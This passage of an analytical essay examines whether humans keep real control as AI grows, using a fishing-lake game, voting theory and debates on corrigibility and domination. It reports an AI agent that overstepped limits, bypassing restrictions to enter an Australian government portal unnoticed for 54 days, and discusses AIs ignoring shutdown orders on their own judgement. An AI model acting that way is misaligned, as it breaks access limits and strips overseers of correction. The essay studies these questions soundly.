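Even if the assumption holds perfectly, humans keep a share of influence but may not use it together. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai complained that people, including himself, use the phrase for two different claims: that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence, and that this would lead to an acceptable outcome. Christiano connects the two with a separate premise. He expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, because otherwise they could make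 some change that all of them preferred. He acknowledges that this isn't obvious, since bargaining can fail. Another commenter agreed that humans with aligned AI and 99 percent of resources would probably keep their 99 percent, provided they weren't fighting among themselves.

### A hundred equal shares of a ruined lake

The hundred households and their stewards show what can happen without that premise. Suppose each household can either take a modest catch, which leaves the fish stock healthy, or fish fully. If all of them take a modest catch, each household scores 0. A household that fishes fully adds 2 to its own score, but the damage to the stock takes 0.05 off the score of each of the hundred households, including its own.

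If only one household fishes fully, it gains 2 − 0.05 = 1.95. The damage to all hundred households totals 5, so the community loses a net 3, but the household that caused the damage bears only a hundredth of it. If *k* households fish fully, each of them gets 2 − 0.05*k*, and each of the others gets −0.05*k*.

| Households fishing fully | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others | Total for all 100 |
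|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | −0.05 | −3 |
| 40 | 0 | −2 | −120 |
| 99 | −2.95 | −4.95 | −297 |
| 100 | −3 | (none) | −300 |

Whatever the others do, a household is 1.95 better off if it fishes fully. So a steward that tries to do the best for its own household, and can't influence anyone else's decision, will fish fully. When all the stewards do this, every household ends up at −3. Once more than forty households fish fully, even those households are worse off than if everyone had kept to a modest catch, but none of them gains by stopping alone.

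Each household began with 1 percent of the fishing power on the lake and still has 1 percent at the end, and humans as a whole have 100 percent. Every steward obeyed, and each matched the best strategy available to any other, so strategy-stealing worked perfectly. The lake was depleted anyway, though nobody chose that outcome.

The symmetry argument can't account for this because shares always add up to 100 percent, however much there is to share, even when everyone on the lake loses at once. Lukas Finnveden made the underlying point in a comment on Christiano's post, where he said that Taylor's argument requires a game in which one side's gain is another's loss, and the real world isn't like that.

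The result depends on the numbers. If a household that fished fully did only 0.01 of damage to each household, the total damage would be 1, less than the 2 it brings in. If everyone fished fully, each household would then be 1 better off. Uncoordinated choices can turn out well, as they often do in ordinary markets, but the households wouldn't have steered towards that result either.

### Could the stewards negotiate?

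Stewards this capable would surely see the problem coming, and could make a binding agreement to keep every catch modest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the general case for such agreements in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He uses the term "negative sum dynamics" for competition that leaves everyone involved worse off than some available alternative. An arms race is an example, if both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of these situations, because nobody wants the bad result and better technology may make it easier to make credible commitments.

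The outcome on the lake depends heavily on how the stewards write the agreement. Suppose each household may join or stay out. If ninety-nine sign and one doesn't, the holdout gets 1.95 and the others get −0.05 each, so every steward would prefer its own household to be the holdout. With only forty-one members, each member would get −2.95, barely better than with no agreement, while each outsider would get −0.95.

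A contract that takes effect only if all hundred stewards sign removes this temptation. If a steward refuses, everyone fishes fully and its household ends up at −3, instead of the 0 it would get if all of them signed.

But signing isn't enough, because a household that secretly breaks the contract still gains 1.95. The expected penalty has to be larger than that, so if inspectors detect half of all cheats, the fine must exceed 3.9. The stewards therefore need a way to measure catches and to collect fines from unwilling households.

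Obedience makes an agreement harder in one respect, because a household can sign it and later order its obedient steward to cheat, and the other stewards know this. The households would have to give up some power over their own stewards, for instance by letting a shared authority overrule the households on the size of the catch. The agreement must also cover everyone who can do serious damage and be in place before the fish are gone.

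Such an agreement could let the hundred households use their shares of influence to steer what happens to the lake, provided that they set the limit and can change it together later. If several limits are possible, they also need a way to choose one. An unalterable treaty would set a direction for the lake, but the households could no longer change it.

The negotiation objection therefore succeeds against a simple version of the argument, in which aligned AI systems ruin the lake because they can't talk to each other. But it doesn't show that keeping a share of influence is the same as steering, because the households would be able to steer only through the agreement and the means to enforce it.

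### Values that lose the competition

Agreements of this kind depend on there being an outcome that everyone prefers. Carlsmith is more worried about cases where there isn't one.

Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. For example, parents who hire a security guard direct the guard's labour by their own values, and they value their children. He expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive in the long run, but this alone wouldn't make human values uncompetitive, because AI systems could do all the work in the service of those values. However, some values may be a handicap even when AI serves them perfectly.

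His main example is an agent he compares to a locust. A paperclip maximiser gathers resources to make something, so it has a reason to avoid waste and could agree with others to do so. A locust only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 percent faster to the next one. Anyone who wants the galaxy for something else can't copy that strategy without losing what they wanted it for, and the locust has no reason to accept a truce.

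A small advantage in growth could eventually offset a large difference in starting shares. In an invented example, locusts hold 1 percent of resources and everyone else holds 99 percent, but the locusts' holdings grow by 1 percent more than everyone else's in each round of expansion. The two sides would hold equal shares after about 460 rounds.

Carlsmith mentions other possible handicaps. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, or may take time to reflect while others press ahead. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents would reject as bad in themselves. He suggests that this competitive disadvantage is the cleanest way to understand the fear behind *Gradual Disempowerment* that things could still go badly wrong after people solve the technical problem of alignment.

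He doesn't claim to have shown that locusts would win. His talk is deliberately abstract, and the answer may depend on the physics of space travel, in which he says he isn't an expert. One commenter thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, which would let those who settled a galaxy hold it against faster rivals. Still, the example shows that a majority can't count on keeping its share merely because its AI systems are loyal and capable.

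It also changes what steering would require. On the lake, a household that cared only about catching as many fish as possible would refuse to sign the contract, and the prospect of a healthy lake would not persuade it. The others would have to stop it by force or by law. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on this sort of competition. He also finds that prospect frightening, because whoever had the power to suppress dangerous values could use it to impose tyranny or stagnation.

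### Would owning the capital keep humans in control?

People who expect AI to take over most work often reply that humans will still own the capital. Rob Wiblin raised this point when he interviewed Duvenaud on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He suggested that if humans own and operate all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to humans, who will be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever.

Some writers think human property could be safe even among AI systems that nobody owned. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the local people to respect property rights. Hanson thinks humans would be reasonably safe among the robots if the law that protected humans was also the law the robots used to keep the peace among themselves.

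Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that AI systems are less likely to overturn a legal order if they have property to lose. Even an AI whose only goal was paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use game theory models to argue that under present law, humans and AI systems would each do best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other side did. They argue that if AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, both sides could gain from many small trades, and conflict would become less attractive.

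Assadi acknowledges that his argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to a different rule about who may own things. They might prefer a rule that protected only AI systems, or only those with a superhuman ability to coordinate. A single AI that surpassed everyone else might not need the existing economy. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he also discussed the British settlers in Tasmania, who had property law among themselves but didn't recognise Aboriginal ownership of the land. A powerful group can therefore respect its own members' property without respecting everyone's.

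Beren Millidge and Duvenaud respond to the ownership argument with the history of the landed aristocracy. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge points out that aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, and that factories and railways needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries, aristocrats were at best a minor force. Duvenaud cites England's aristocrats as people who could see what was happening and somehow missed most of the new wealth.

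One reason, according to Millidge, is that capital had mostly meant farmland, which couldn't match the returns of the new factories. Landowners couldn't invest in everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could hardly buy into. Even today, no fund holds every start-up. They also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, because only the industrialists knew what a factory there would earn. Millidge expects independent AI agents to use similar advantages to build up and reinvest their own capital, so that the human share shrinks with each round of growth.

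Millidge argues that losing even 1 percent of new value to AI agents in each round would start a geometric decline. That may be true, but the speed of the decline matters a great deal. Suppose the economy doubles in each round, everyone reinvests everything, and AI agents keep all the income from their own capital plus a fixed fraction of the income from human-owned capital. If humans own everything at the start and the fraction is 1 percent, they still own about 95 percent after ten rounds, when the economy is 1,024 times as large. If the fraction is 50 percent, they own less than 6 percent. Millidge guesses that incumbents today capture less than half of new value, which would make the decline fast.

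In the fast case, humans lose their share but still have an income, and are about 58 times as rich as when they started. Millidge likewise thinks people could live in extraordinary abundance while their share of the economy approached zero. Hanson, who compares humans to retirees, similarly expects their retirement income to buy them a "comfortable if not central place".

A large income may not be enough in the long run, though, because some goods are in limited supply. Duvenaud imagines a family living on an acre of land while the machine economy grows around it, until land or energy becomes scarce and other uses for that acre are worth far more. In the example above, if the price of land rose in step with the whole economy, humans would be 58 times as rich but could buy only about an eighteenth as much land as before. Duvenaud admits he can't decisively rule out humans collecting a small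 rent forever, but he doubts that people who neither produced anything nor made the decisions would keep their property rights in a machine economy.

The history is less clear than the argument makes it seem. Commenters on Millidge's post disagreed about whether the nobility lost out at all. One said the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice only the families that survived and forget the French royals and the Qing dynasty. None of them had figures for what typically happened to an aristocratic family. Duvenaud believes English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, while Millidge thinks many of their descendants live better than a powerful lord once did.

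A more basic difference between the two cases is also that industrialists worked for themselves, whereas an AI system with intent alignment works for someone else. Another commenter argued that aristocrats would probably have kept their position if the percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them had matched their percentage of the capital. This is strategy-stealing again, and it is a good reply to the claim that humans must lose their share. Millidge's argument about dilution depends on AI agents that accumulate wealth for themselves, and he recommends preventing their creation.

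But the reply doesn't show that humans would steer where things go. Millidge also argues that they could keep all their shares and still have little say in what companies do. Owners usually know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with a small stake in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. He says ownership mostly lets investors prevent the worst abuses. AI managers who think faster and work in industries that humans don't understand would widen this gap in knowledge. Intent alignment would help, since the managers would try to do what the owners wanted, but the owners would still have to want something in particular and agree on it.

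Rutger Claassen (2021) argues in *Property and Political Power* that property gives its owner political power only when it is "discretionary", meaning that the owner can use it as capital and decide where to invest it. Someone who receives a monthly pension has an income but no such discretion. Even owners with full discretion may fail to steer where things go, as when the households own every boat on the lake and can send them wherever they like, but the lake still ends up at −300.

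### Small shares that decide the outcome

A very small share of influence can be enough to steer. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes in a parliament where passing a law takes 51 percent. Any two parties can pass a law together, but none can alone, so the party with 2 percent is exactly as powerful as each of the large ones. If there are only two parties, with 51 and 49 percent, the smaller one can't pass or block anything, although it has nearly half the votes.

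In discussing bargaining, Christiano describes a more alarming case, in which agents with 1 percent of the world's resources might be able to threaten to destroy the world unless they received half of those resources. Those holding the other 99 percent couldn't make the same threat, because they wanted the world to survive.

The unanimous contract on the lake gives every household a milder version of this power. Since the contract fails without all hundred signatures, one household could refuse to sign until the others paid it. The other ninety-nine each gain 3 if the contract takes effect, so together they could pay almost 297 and still come out ahead. A household with only 1 percent of the boats may therefore be able to decide who gets most of the benefit.

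People could own little and still have a large say over the direction of civilisation. If they held 1 percent of all wealth and an effective veto over wars, constitutional changes and the building of new kinds of AI, they would have more say than if they owned 99 percent and never acted together. But a veto only lets its holder block a proposal, not choose what happens instead, unless the others want agreement badly enough to make concessions.

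A veto works only as long as others respect it. Duvenaud compares humans in a machine economy to kings who began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. British monarchs still have the formal right to refuse assent to any bill Parliament passes, but the last to do so was Queen Anne, in 1708.

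## Is it enough that humans could step in?

British monarchs have assented to every bill for three centuries, but that record doesn't show whether they still have any control over legislation. That depends on what would happen if the monarch refused assent today. If the bill failed, the monarch would have had some control all along. If Parliament found a way to pass it anyway, which seems much more likely, the right to refuse is only a formality.

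The claim that humans control AI because they could always step in is also about counterfactual control, meaning what would happen if they tried. A history of AI running without problems therefore doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

### Two AIs that behave alike

Suppose the hundred households replace their stewards with a single AI that manages the whole lake. The households want 10,000 fish in the lake, and there are 10,000. A "fixed" AI would produce this result because its own goal is a lake with 10,000 fish, while a "responsive" AI would produce it because it carries out whatever the households decide together. Both do the same work every day, and the households have no complaints about either.

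We can tell the two AIs apart by changing what the households want and seeing whether the outcome follows. If the households decide that 8,000 fish would be enough, because they would like to sell the rest and pay for a doctor, the responsive AI lets the stock fall to 8,000. The fixed AI keeps it at 10,000, and would do the same if they asked for 12,000. Before the households changed their minds, either AI gave them outcome satisfaction, but only the responsive one gave them counterfactual control.

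Let *w* be the stock the households want and *S*(*w*) the stock they get. With both AIs, *S*(10,000) = 10,000. Counterfactual control requires *S*(*w*) to equal *w*, or come close to it, for other values of *w* as well. If an AI accepted any target from 8,000 to 12,000 but refused to empty the lake, the households would be in control only within that range.

The test changes what the households want and keeps everything else the same, including the weather. Otherwise, a drought might shrink the fish stock and also persuade the households to settle for fewer fish, and the outcome would then match their new wishes without being caused by them. The test can also mislead if the AI shapes what people want, because their wishes then partly reflect the AI's plans.

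The households could test this on a small scale by asking for 9,900 fish. But an AI that accepted a small change might refuse a large one, so a small trial is weak evidence about the cases that matter most.

### When an unused power is still control

A driving instructor with a second brake pedal might never touch it during a lesson. The pupil does all the driving, but the instructor still controls whether the car goes through a red light, because she would brake if the pupil didn't. It would be odd to say that she had no control until the pupil made a mistake.

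An unused power can also affect what happens now, if those subject to it expect people to use it. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that central bank independence works partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. Legislators also question the bank's officials, and politicians decide who replaces them. A bank that wants to keep its independence has a reason to stay within its mandate, so legislators have some actual control even in years when they pass no law about the bank.

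If the instructor falls asleep, she still has her pedal and the right to use it, but she has no control over the car. Rost argues that a formal override of an AI likewise isn't enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. They have to notice that something is wrong, agree on what to do, act in time and be able to cope with the consequences of stopping. The AI also has to obey.

Even good odds at each step can leave poor odds overall. In an invented example, people notice a serious problem 90 percent of the time. When they notice, they agree on a response while there is still time to act in 70 percent of cases. If they agree, they can bear the cost of stopping in 80 percent of cases, and if they go ahead, the AI obeys in 90 percent. The chance that they succeed is then

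0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45.

People with an undisputed right to intervene would succeed in fewer than half the cases where they needed to. Each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so the figures can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent.

Making the AI perfectly obedient would raise the overall chance only to 0.50, while raising the chance of timely agreement from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.58. This comparison depends on the AI already being fairly obedient. If it obeyed only a tenth of the time, the overall chance would be about 0.05, and improving the other steps could never raise it above 0.1.

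The calculation can also be too pessimistic. If a problem develops slowly, people may get another try, and a second attempt with the same odds, independent of the first, would raise the chance of success to about 0.70. Some safeguards also don't require every step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then act. But they add that automatic limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards block dangerous actions without anyone detecting them. For example, a boat that can hold only one day's quota limits the catch even if nobody is watching.

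Several safeguards together may offer less protection than they appear to. Rost notes that a central bank can be opaque in its reasoning but still have to answer to a legislature and lose its leaders if it performs badly. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, all these checks would depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so they could all fail together. If three checks each miss a fifth of problems, fewer than one problem in a hundred gets past all three when the checks are independent, but a fifth get through when they all miss the same problems.

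### Noticing, and being able to afford to stop

One case of late detection involved an OpenAI agent in 2026. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine in an internal test of its capabilities. When it couldn't get some of the information, it bypassed the restrictions and, on 18 June, entered the system behind the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. It wrote files to an internal server and accessed both public and non-public files, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports. The government said it didn't believe the agent had reached any personal information.

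OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, while investigating misaligned behaviour by its models. It took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and did so by emailing a public inbox. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service, five days later.

OpenAI could presumably have ended the test at any moment, and neither report describes the agent resisting. But for 54 days nobody at the company knew about the breach, so this power was no use against it. The Australian government, which owned the files, didn't hear about it for 84 days. The technical details are still not public. A single case also can't show how common such delays are, especially since people only learn about breaches that someone eventually notices.

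People may notice a problem and still act too late. If the households meet only in spring, a problem that appears in June can empty the lake before they next vote. People may also have to stop more than one system. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI service may run as many copies across several organisations and countries. And if people or other software have already acted on harmful output, a shutdown can prevent further damage without reversing what has happened.

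The cost of shutting down an AI can deter people from doing it, even when the shutdown would work perfectly. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation may keep its authority to shut an AI down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. In an invented example, an AI runs a water company's pumps. If switching it off would cut off a city's water for a week and cost £40 million, the managers will tolerate any fault they expect to cost less than that. If the company employs people who can run the pumps by hand for £2 million, the managers will step in over much smaller faults. The managers have the same legal powers over the same AI in both cases, but they have much more control when the company has trained staff.

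Each year without trouble makes those staff look like a waste of money. Rost describes a similar process in government, where legislators see an AI authority perform well in one area and then hand it others. They authorise every step democratically, but their own authority shrinks. Sienicki and Sienicki also ask whether people can reverse such a delegation in practice. They recommend independent backup systems, human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how many organisations have lost the ability to manage without their AI. An organisation can, however, check whether it still has that ability by rehearsing a shutdown.

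### Why would an AI obey?

An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it, including by shutting it down or changing its goals, even though it has incentives to resist. Rost, who takes this definition from Soares and colleagues, thinks corrigibility is the most important requirement for a superintelligent authority and also the most paradoxical, because such an AI would have to accept constraints it could overcome.

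Rost considers several ways this might happen. The AI might value accepting the constraints, but then people would have to give it that value, which is the alignment problem again. Its design might make escape impossible however intelligent it was, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. It might be too weak to escape, but then it wouldn't be a superintelligence. Finally, it might conclude on its own that governing well depended on keeping people's trust. Rost leaves this possibility open, though he isn't sure it differs from the AI having the right values.

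An AI that obeyed for its own reasons would pass the households' test, because they would get 8,000 fish if they wanted 8,000. They might still worry about what would happen if its reasons changed.

### Turning the test round

If an unused power counts as control when humans have it, it should also count when an AI has it. The reverse test changes the AI's goals and keeps people's wishes the same. In the table, the lake starts with 10,000 fish, the number everyone wants. "Constrained" means that something reliably prevents the AI from acting against the households' decisions.

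| AI | Stock if the households came to want 8,000 | Stock if only the AI came to want 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, unconstrained | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Responsive, unconstrained | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Responsive, constrained | 8,000 | 10,000 |

If an AI is responsive but unconstrained, a change in what either the households or the AI wants would change the outcome. The households have counterfactual control, but only while the AI continues to defer to them.

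Philip Pettit, who described citizens' control over their state as influence with a direction, calls this kind of dependence domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his 1996 definition: one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. People can therefore be unfree even if no one ever obstructs them. Pettit compares them to a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes but can pull on the reins at any time.

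The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI in 2023 and concluded that even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way, so people should not want one to exist.

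Sparrow argues that it wouldn't be enough for a friendly AI to ask people what they wanted before it acted. A government must do more than listen to its citizens, he says, because their ultimate check on its power is that they can overthrow it. He doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence, so even one with good intentions would be like a benevolent dictator.

Luck responds that the same reasoning would require people to want God not to exist, since God could also interfere at will. That will trouble anyone who hopes there is a God, but others can accept the conclusion. A more direct reply is that a friendly AI might not be able to interfere at will, because of its own nature or because institutions would stop it.

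Sparrow accepts that human freedom would survive if the AI could not act against humanity's interests. But he doubts that people could build such an AI, and he questions whether something with hard limits on what it can want would count as an agent. Luck answers the point about agency well by noting that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

But it matters which goal the AI is unable to abandon. If its permanent goal is a lake with 10,000 fish, the households needn't fear that the goal will change, but they can't choose 8,000 fish instead. They can choose 8,000 if the AI is permanently disposed to carry out their decisions. Sparrow also warns that an AI with permanent goals might be mistaken about what is good for people and be impossible to correct.

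Institutions could limit an AI's power without changing its goals. Many people are strong enough to knock down a stranger in the street, but they aren't the stranger's masters, because the police and courts would stop them from doing it with impunity. Bales suggests in a footnote that AI systems might likewise develop institutions that limit AI systems' power over humans or make it legitimate. This might happen if some of the systems cared about human flourishing and built safeguards against those that didn't. He thinks this is unlikely if AI systems are indifferent to human flourishing, as his paper assumes.

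Such an institution would protect people, but people wouldn't necessarily control it. Luck cites Arnold and Harris's definition, under which power is arbitrary unless effective rules reliably give the person subject to it control over how it is used. Rules that AI systems could make and repeal among themselves would not meet that standard. People would depend on the goodwill of a group of AIs instead of a single one. If people could bring complaints to the institution, change its rules and rely on it to comply, Sparrow's objection would be much weaker.

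Rost doubts that institutional reform can solve the problem. The usual remedies for domination are to strengthen oversight, narrow a mandate or replace officials, but none removes a gap in capability. His conclusion fits the case he examines, in which one AI authority is far more capable than everyone who oversees it. It is less convincing if there are many equally capable systems and most of them answer to people, who could then use them against any AI that stopped obeying. Rost himself suggests that a workable arrangement would need several AI systems that check one another, though this would still fail if they shared the same flaw.

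Luck also argues that some domination might be worth accepting. He imagines future people who grow decadent and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them, but one that dominated them could stop them. Luck prefers the AI that could intervene, though he isn't confident that a real superintelligence would use such power well. His example gives a reason to want less freedom, but people are not in control of decisions that an AI can overrule, even if it does so for their own good.

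### What people would approve on reflection

The households' wishes in these examples are the ones they have at the time. A different counterfactual is what they would approve of if they were well informed and thought carefully. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discussed this in the comments on Christiano's post about the strategy-stealing assumption.

Christiano described an AI that would make money for its user and ensure that the user remained in control of it. Wei Dai asked him which of the user's preferences such an AI would satisfy. Christiano answered that "remain in control" has to mean what the user would, on reflection, count as control, and he said the same about "become better informed" and "shut down". The AI would not aim to satisfy the user's present judgement, because users may be unable to tell whether they are in control.

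He has a good reason for this. If an AI shows the households a false reading of 10,000 fish when only 2,000 are left, they may sincerely say they are in control of the lake, but they would withdraw the claim once they learned the truth. An AI that aimed only to make people feel in control could succeed by deceiving them.

Wei Dai objected that this was a long way from the original meaning of corrigibility. He quoted the paper that introduced the term, which requires an AI at least to tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to manipulate or deceive them. The AI should also tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself. An AI guided by its user's reflective preferences would instead act against the user's physical attempt to shut it down if it believed, rightly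 or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running.

Under the reflective meaning, people could therefore "remain in control" of an AI that ignored their order to stop. The AI's actions would still depend on what people would approve of on reflection, provided it predicted this correctly, but might not depend on the orders they actually gave.

Christiano replied that he didn't equate corrigibility with satisfying reflective preferences. The kind of AI he had in mind would be corrigible if people wanted that on reflection, and he thought robustness might be a reason to insist on corrigibility even if they didn't. He also expected that a well-calibrated AI that understood people well would be right on average if it decided not to be corrigible.

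An AI that is usually right about which shutdown orders to ignore may still do more harm than one that always obeys. Suppose people give a hundred shutdown orders, of which ten are justified and ninety are mistakes they would regret on reflection. Obeying a mistaken order does 1 unit of harm, so an AI that obeys every order does 90 units. A second AI judges correctly 95 percent of the time whether an order is mistaken, and ignores those it thinks are. On average, it obeys 4.5 mistaken orders and ignores 0.5 justified ones. If ignoring a justified order does 100 units of harm, the second AI does 54.5 units in total, and people are better off with it. If ignoring a justified order does 1,000 units, the total is 504.5, and people are much better off with the AI that always obeys. The two AIs do equal harm when ignoring a justified order does 171 units.

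The example optimistically assumes that the AI judges justified and mistaken orders equally well. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI might correctly learn that its user wants it to be corrigible now, but learn the wrong way to work out what the user would want on reflection. It might also start with false beliefs about the user's mind. Either error could be why people are trying to shut the AI down, and could also lead the AI to conclude that they don't really want to.

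## If people get what they want, are they in control?

If an AI ignored a shutdown order because it had correctly predicted what people would want on reflection, they would get an outcome they approved of, but they wouldn't have decided on it. The political philosopher Brian Barry examined a similar distinction in politics in his 1980 article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?"

Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote Barry's definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability, and success is the sum of the two. If a household on the lake gets its preferred catch limit 60 percent of the time when it skips the spring meeting and 75 percent of the time when it attends, its luck is 0.60, its decisiveness is 0.15 and its success is 0.75.

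Barry measures power by how much opposition someone could overcome, so having a strong friend with similar interests doesn't add to it. If Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. Such luck can end, as it did for the Taliban when their interests stopped matching those of the United States. People whose wishes happened to match the aims of a very capable AI would be in a similar position.

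### How often does a voter get their way?

Voting theory makes Barry's distinction precise. *Success versus decisiveness* (Valenciano, Laruelle and Martínez, 2004) calls a voter successful if the result is the one they voted for, and decisive if their vote was also crucial to it. A voter is lucky if they are successful but not decisive.

Assume that every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of everyone else, and let *D* be the chance that a particular voter is decisive. The rest of the time, the other voters have already settled the result, so it matches this voter's choice in half of those cases. The chance of success is therefore

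*S* = *D* + (1 − *D*)/2 = 1/2 + *D*/2.

When three people decide by majority, each is decisive if the other two disagree, which happens half the time. So *D* is 1/2 and *S* is 3/4. For someone with no vote, *D* is 0, but *S* is still 1/2, because the result matches their wishes half the time by chance. In a larger group, a vote makes little difference. If ninety-nine households vote, each is decisive about 8 percent of the time and gets its way about 54 percent of the time, 4 points more often than a household without a vote.

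Valenciano and his co-authors applied this model to voting rules for the European Union's Council of Ministers, in which 25 governments were to vote. Under the rule from the Nice summit of 2000, a proposal needed so much support that 96.4 percent of proposals would fail. When Malta, the smallest state, voted against a proposal, it would fail 96.7 percent of the time. Malta's vote hardly mattered, though, because the other governments would have rejected nearly all of those proposals anyway.

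Valenciano and colleagues prove that the formula works for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. Real votes are correlated, because people share interests and belong to the same parties. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, therefore calculate success and decisiveness from both the voting rule and the voters' behaviour. Barry's sum still holds however people vote, but luck can now be anything from 0 to 1.

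| Situation | Chance of being decisive | Chance of being lucky | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three independent voters | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| No vote, and wishes independent of the voters' | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No vote, but always agrees with the majority | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One of three voters who always agree | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One of three voters, always opposed by the other two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

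A person with no vote who always agrees with the majority gets their way every time, and so does each member of a three-person committee whose members always agree. None of them is ever decisive. But the committee members have power in Barry's sense, because any one of them could decide the outcome if the other two disagreed. Detecting this difference takes a counterfactual test like the one on the lake, because a record of votes and results can't show it.

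Researchers face this problem in real politics too, as Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did when they studied ordinary Americans' influence on policy. In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) compared what the European Parliament wanted with what it got. They used models of the legislative process to separate the Parliament's own power from its luck in holding positions similar to those of other EU bodies. They found that the Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, a procedure that lets it reject a law, but had also been lucky.

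### Luck that lasts

Keith Dowding, a political scientist, calls a group "systematically lucky" when it gets what it wants without acting because of the way society is structured. The term might also fit people who got what they wanted from AI systems for decades. Dowding's main example is the owners of capital in a democracy with competing parties. Governments that must soon face an election can't risk the upheaval of moving to a socialist economy, so the owners seldom need to intervene. Dowding separates luck from power by asking what would happen if someone challenged the owners' interests. If the owners were merely lucky, they couldn't respond.

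Lukes and Haglund reply that luck explains nothing here. When outcomes repeatedly match a group's interests, something keeps producing the match. Politicians' chances of re-election depend heavily on how the owners of capital behave, so owners constrain politicians just by running their businesses. The owners' power also varies by country. Income distribution and welfare are different in Scandinavia, which has a social democratic history, and Lukes and Haglund attribute the difference to political choices. Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, defends his term against similar criticism from Barry.

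The two sides disagree partly about a word, but both make a point that applies to AI. Lukes and Haglund are right to ask what keeps outcomes in line with what people want, and Dowding's test shows whether people could do anything if the outcomes stopped matching.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that someone in a rich country today can reliably buy coffee, although the farmers, hauliers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own benefit. The buyer gets the coffee because they have money, and they usually have money because they can do useful work. They may never have tried to influence the coffee trade, but they and millions of others could stop buying or stop working, and businesses have to allow for that. Their reliable supply of coffee therefore depends on a power they rarely notice they have, even though it looks like luck.

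### Prosperity with less and less influence

If AI took over most work, people would lose much of this power, though they might not become poorer. In relative disempowerment, they would still receive money from capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income, and rising prosperity might hide their loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as vast computing facilities running calculations that humans neither understand nor need.

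In absolute disempowerment, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities, even though the economy was still wealthy overall. The economy might also specialise so heavily in serving AI that nobody maintained the infrastructure and supply chains that people depend on.

Barry's terms help explain why the milder condition could be dangerous even while it is pleasant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people now get their way on 80 percent of economic questions, with luck accounting for 50 points and decisiveness for 30. After AI takes over, luck rises to 90 points and decisiveness falls to zero. People get their way more often than before and would probably say things had improved. But if AI-run firms later want the land people live on, luck might fall to 20 points, and people would have no decisiveness to make up for it.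 States and economies have treated people appallingly in the past, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they still relied on people.

Under these definitions, relative disempowerment need not become absolute, since people might stay lucky for as long as they exist. Kulveit and colleagues would still regard this as an enormous loss of human potential, even if the quality of life never fell below its current level, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards ends it chose.

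That judgement doesn't follow from their broad definition of alignment. Under that definition, an economy that kept everyone content would be well aligned, unless people also wanted influence itself. They may mean that people would receive far less than those resources could have given them, which is a complaint about outcomes. Or they may mean that choosing how to use the resources matters in itself.

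### Having a part in the result

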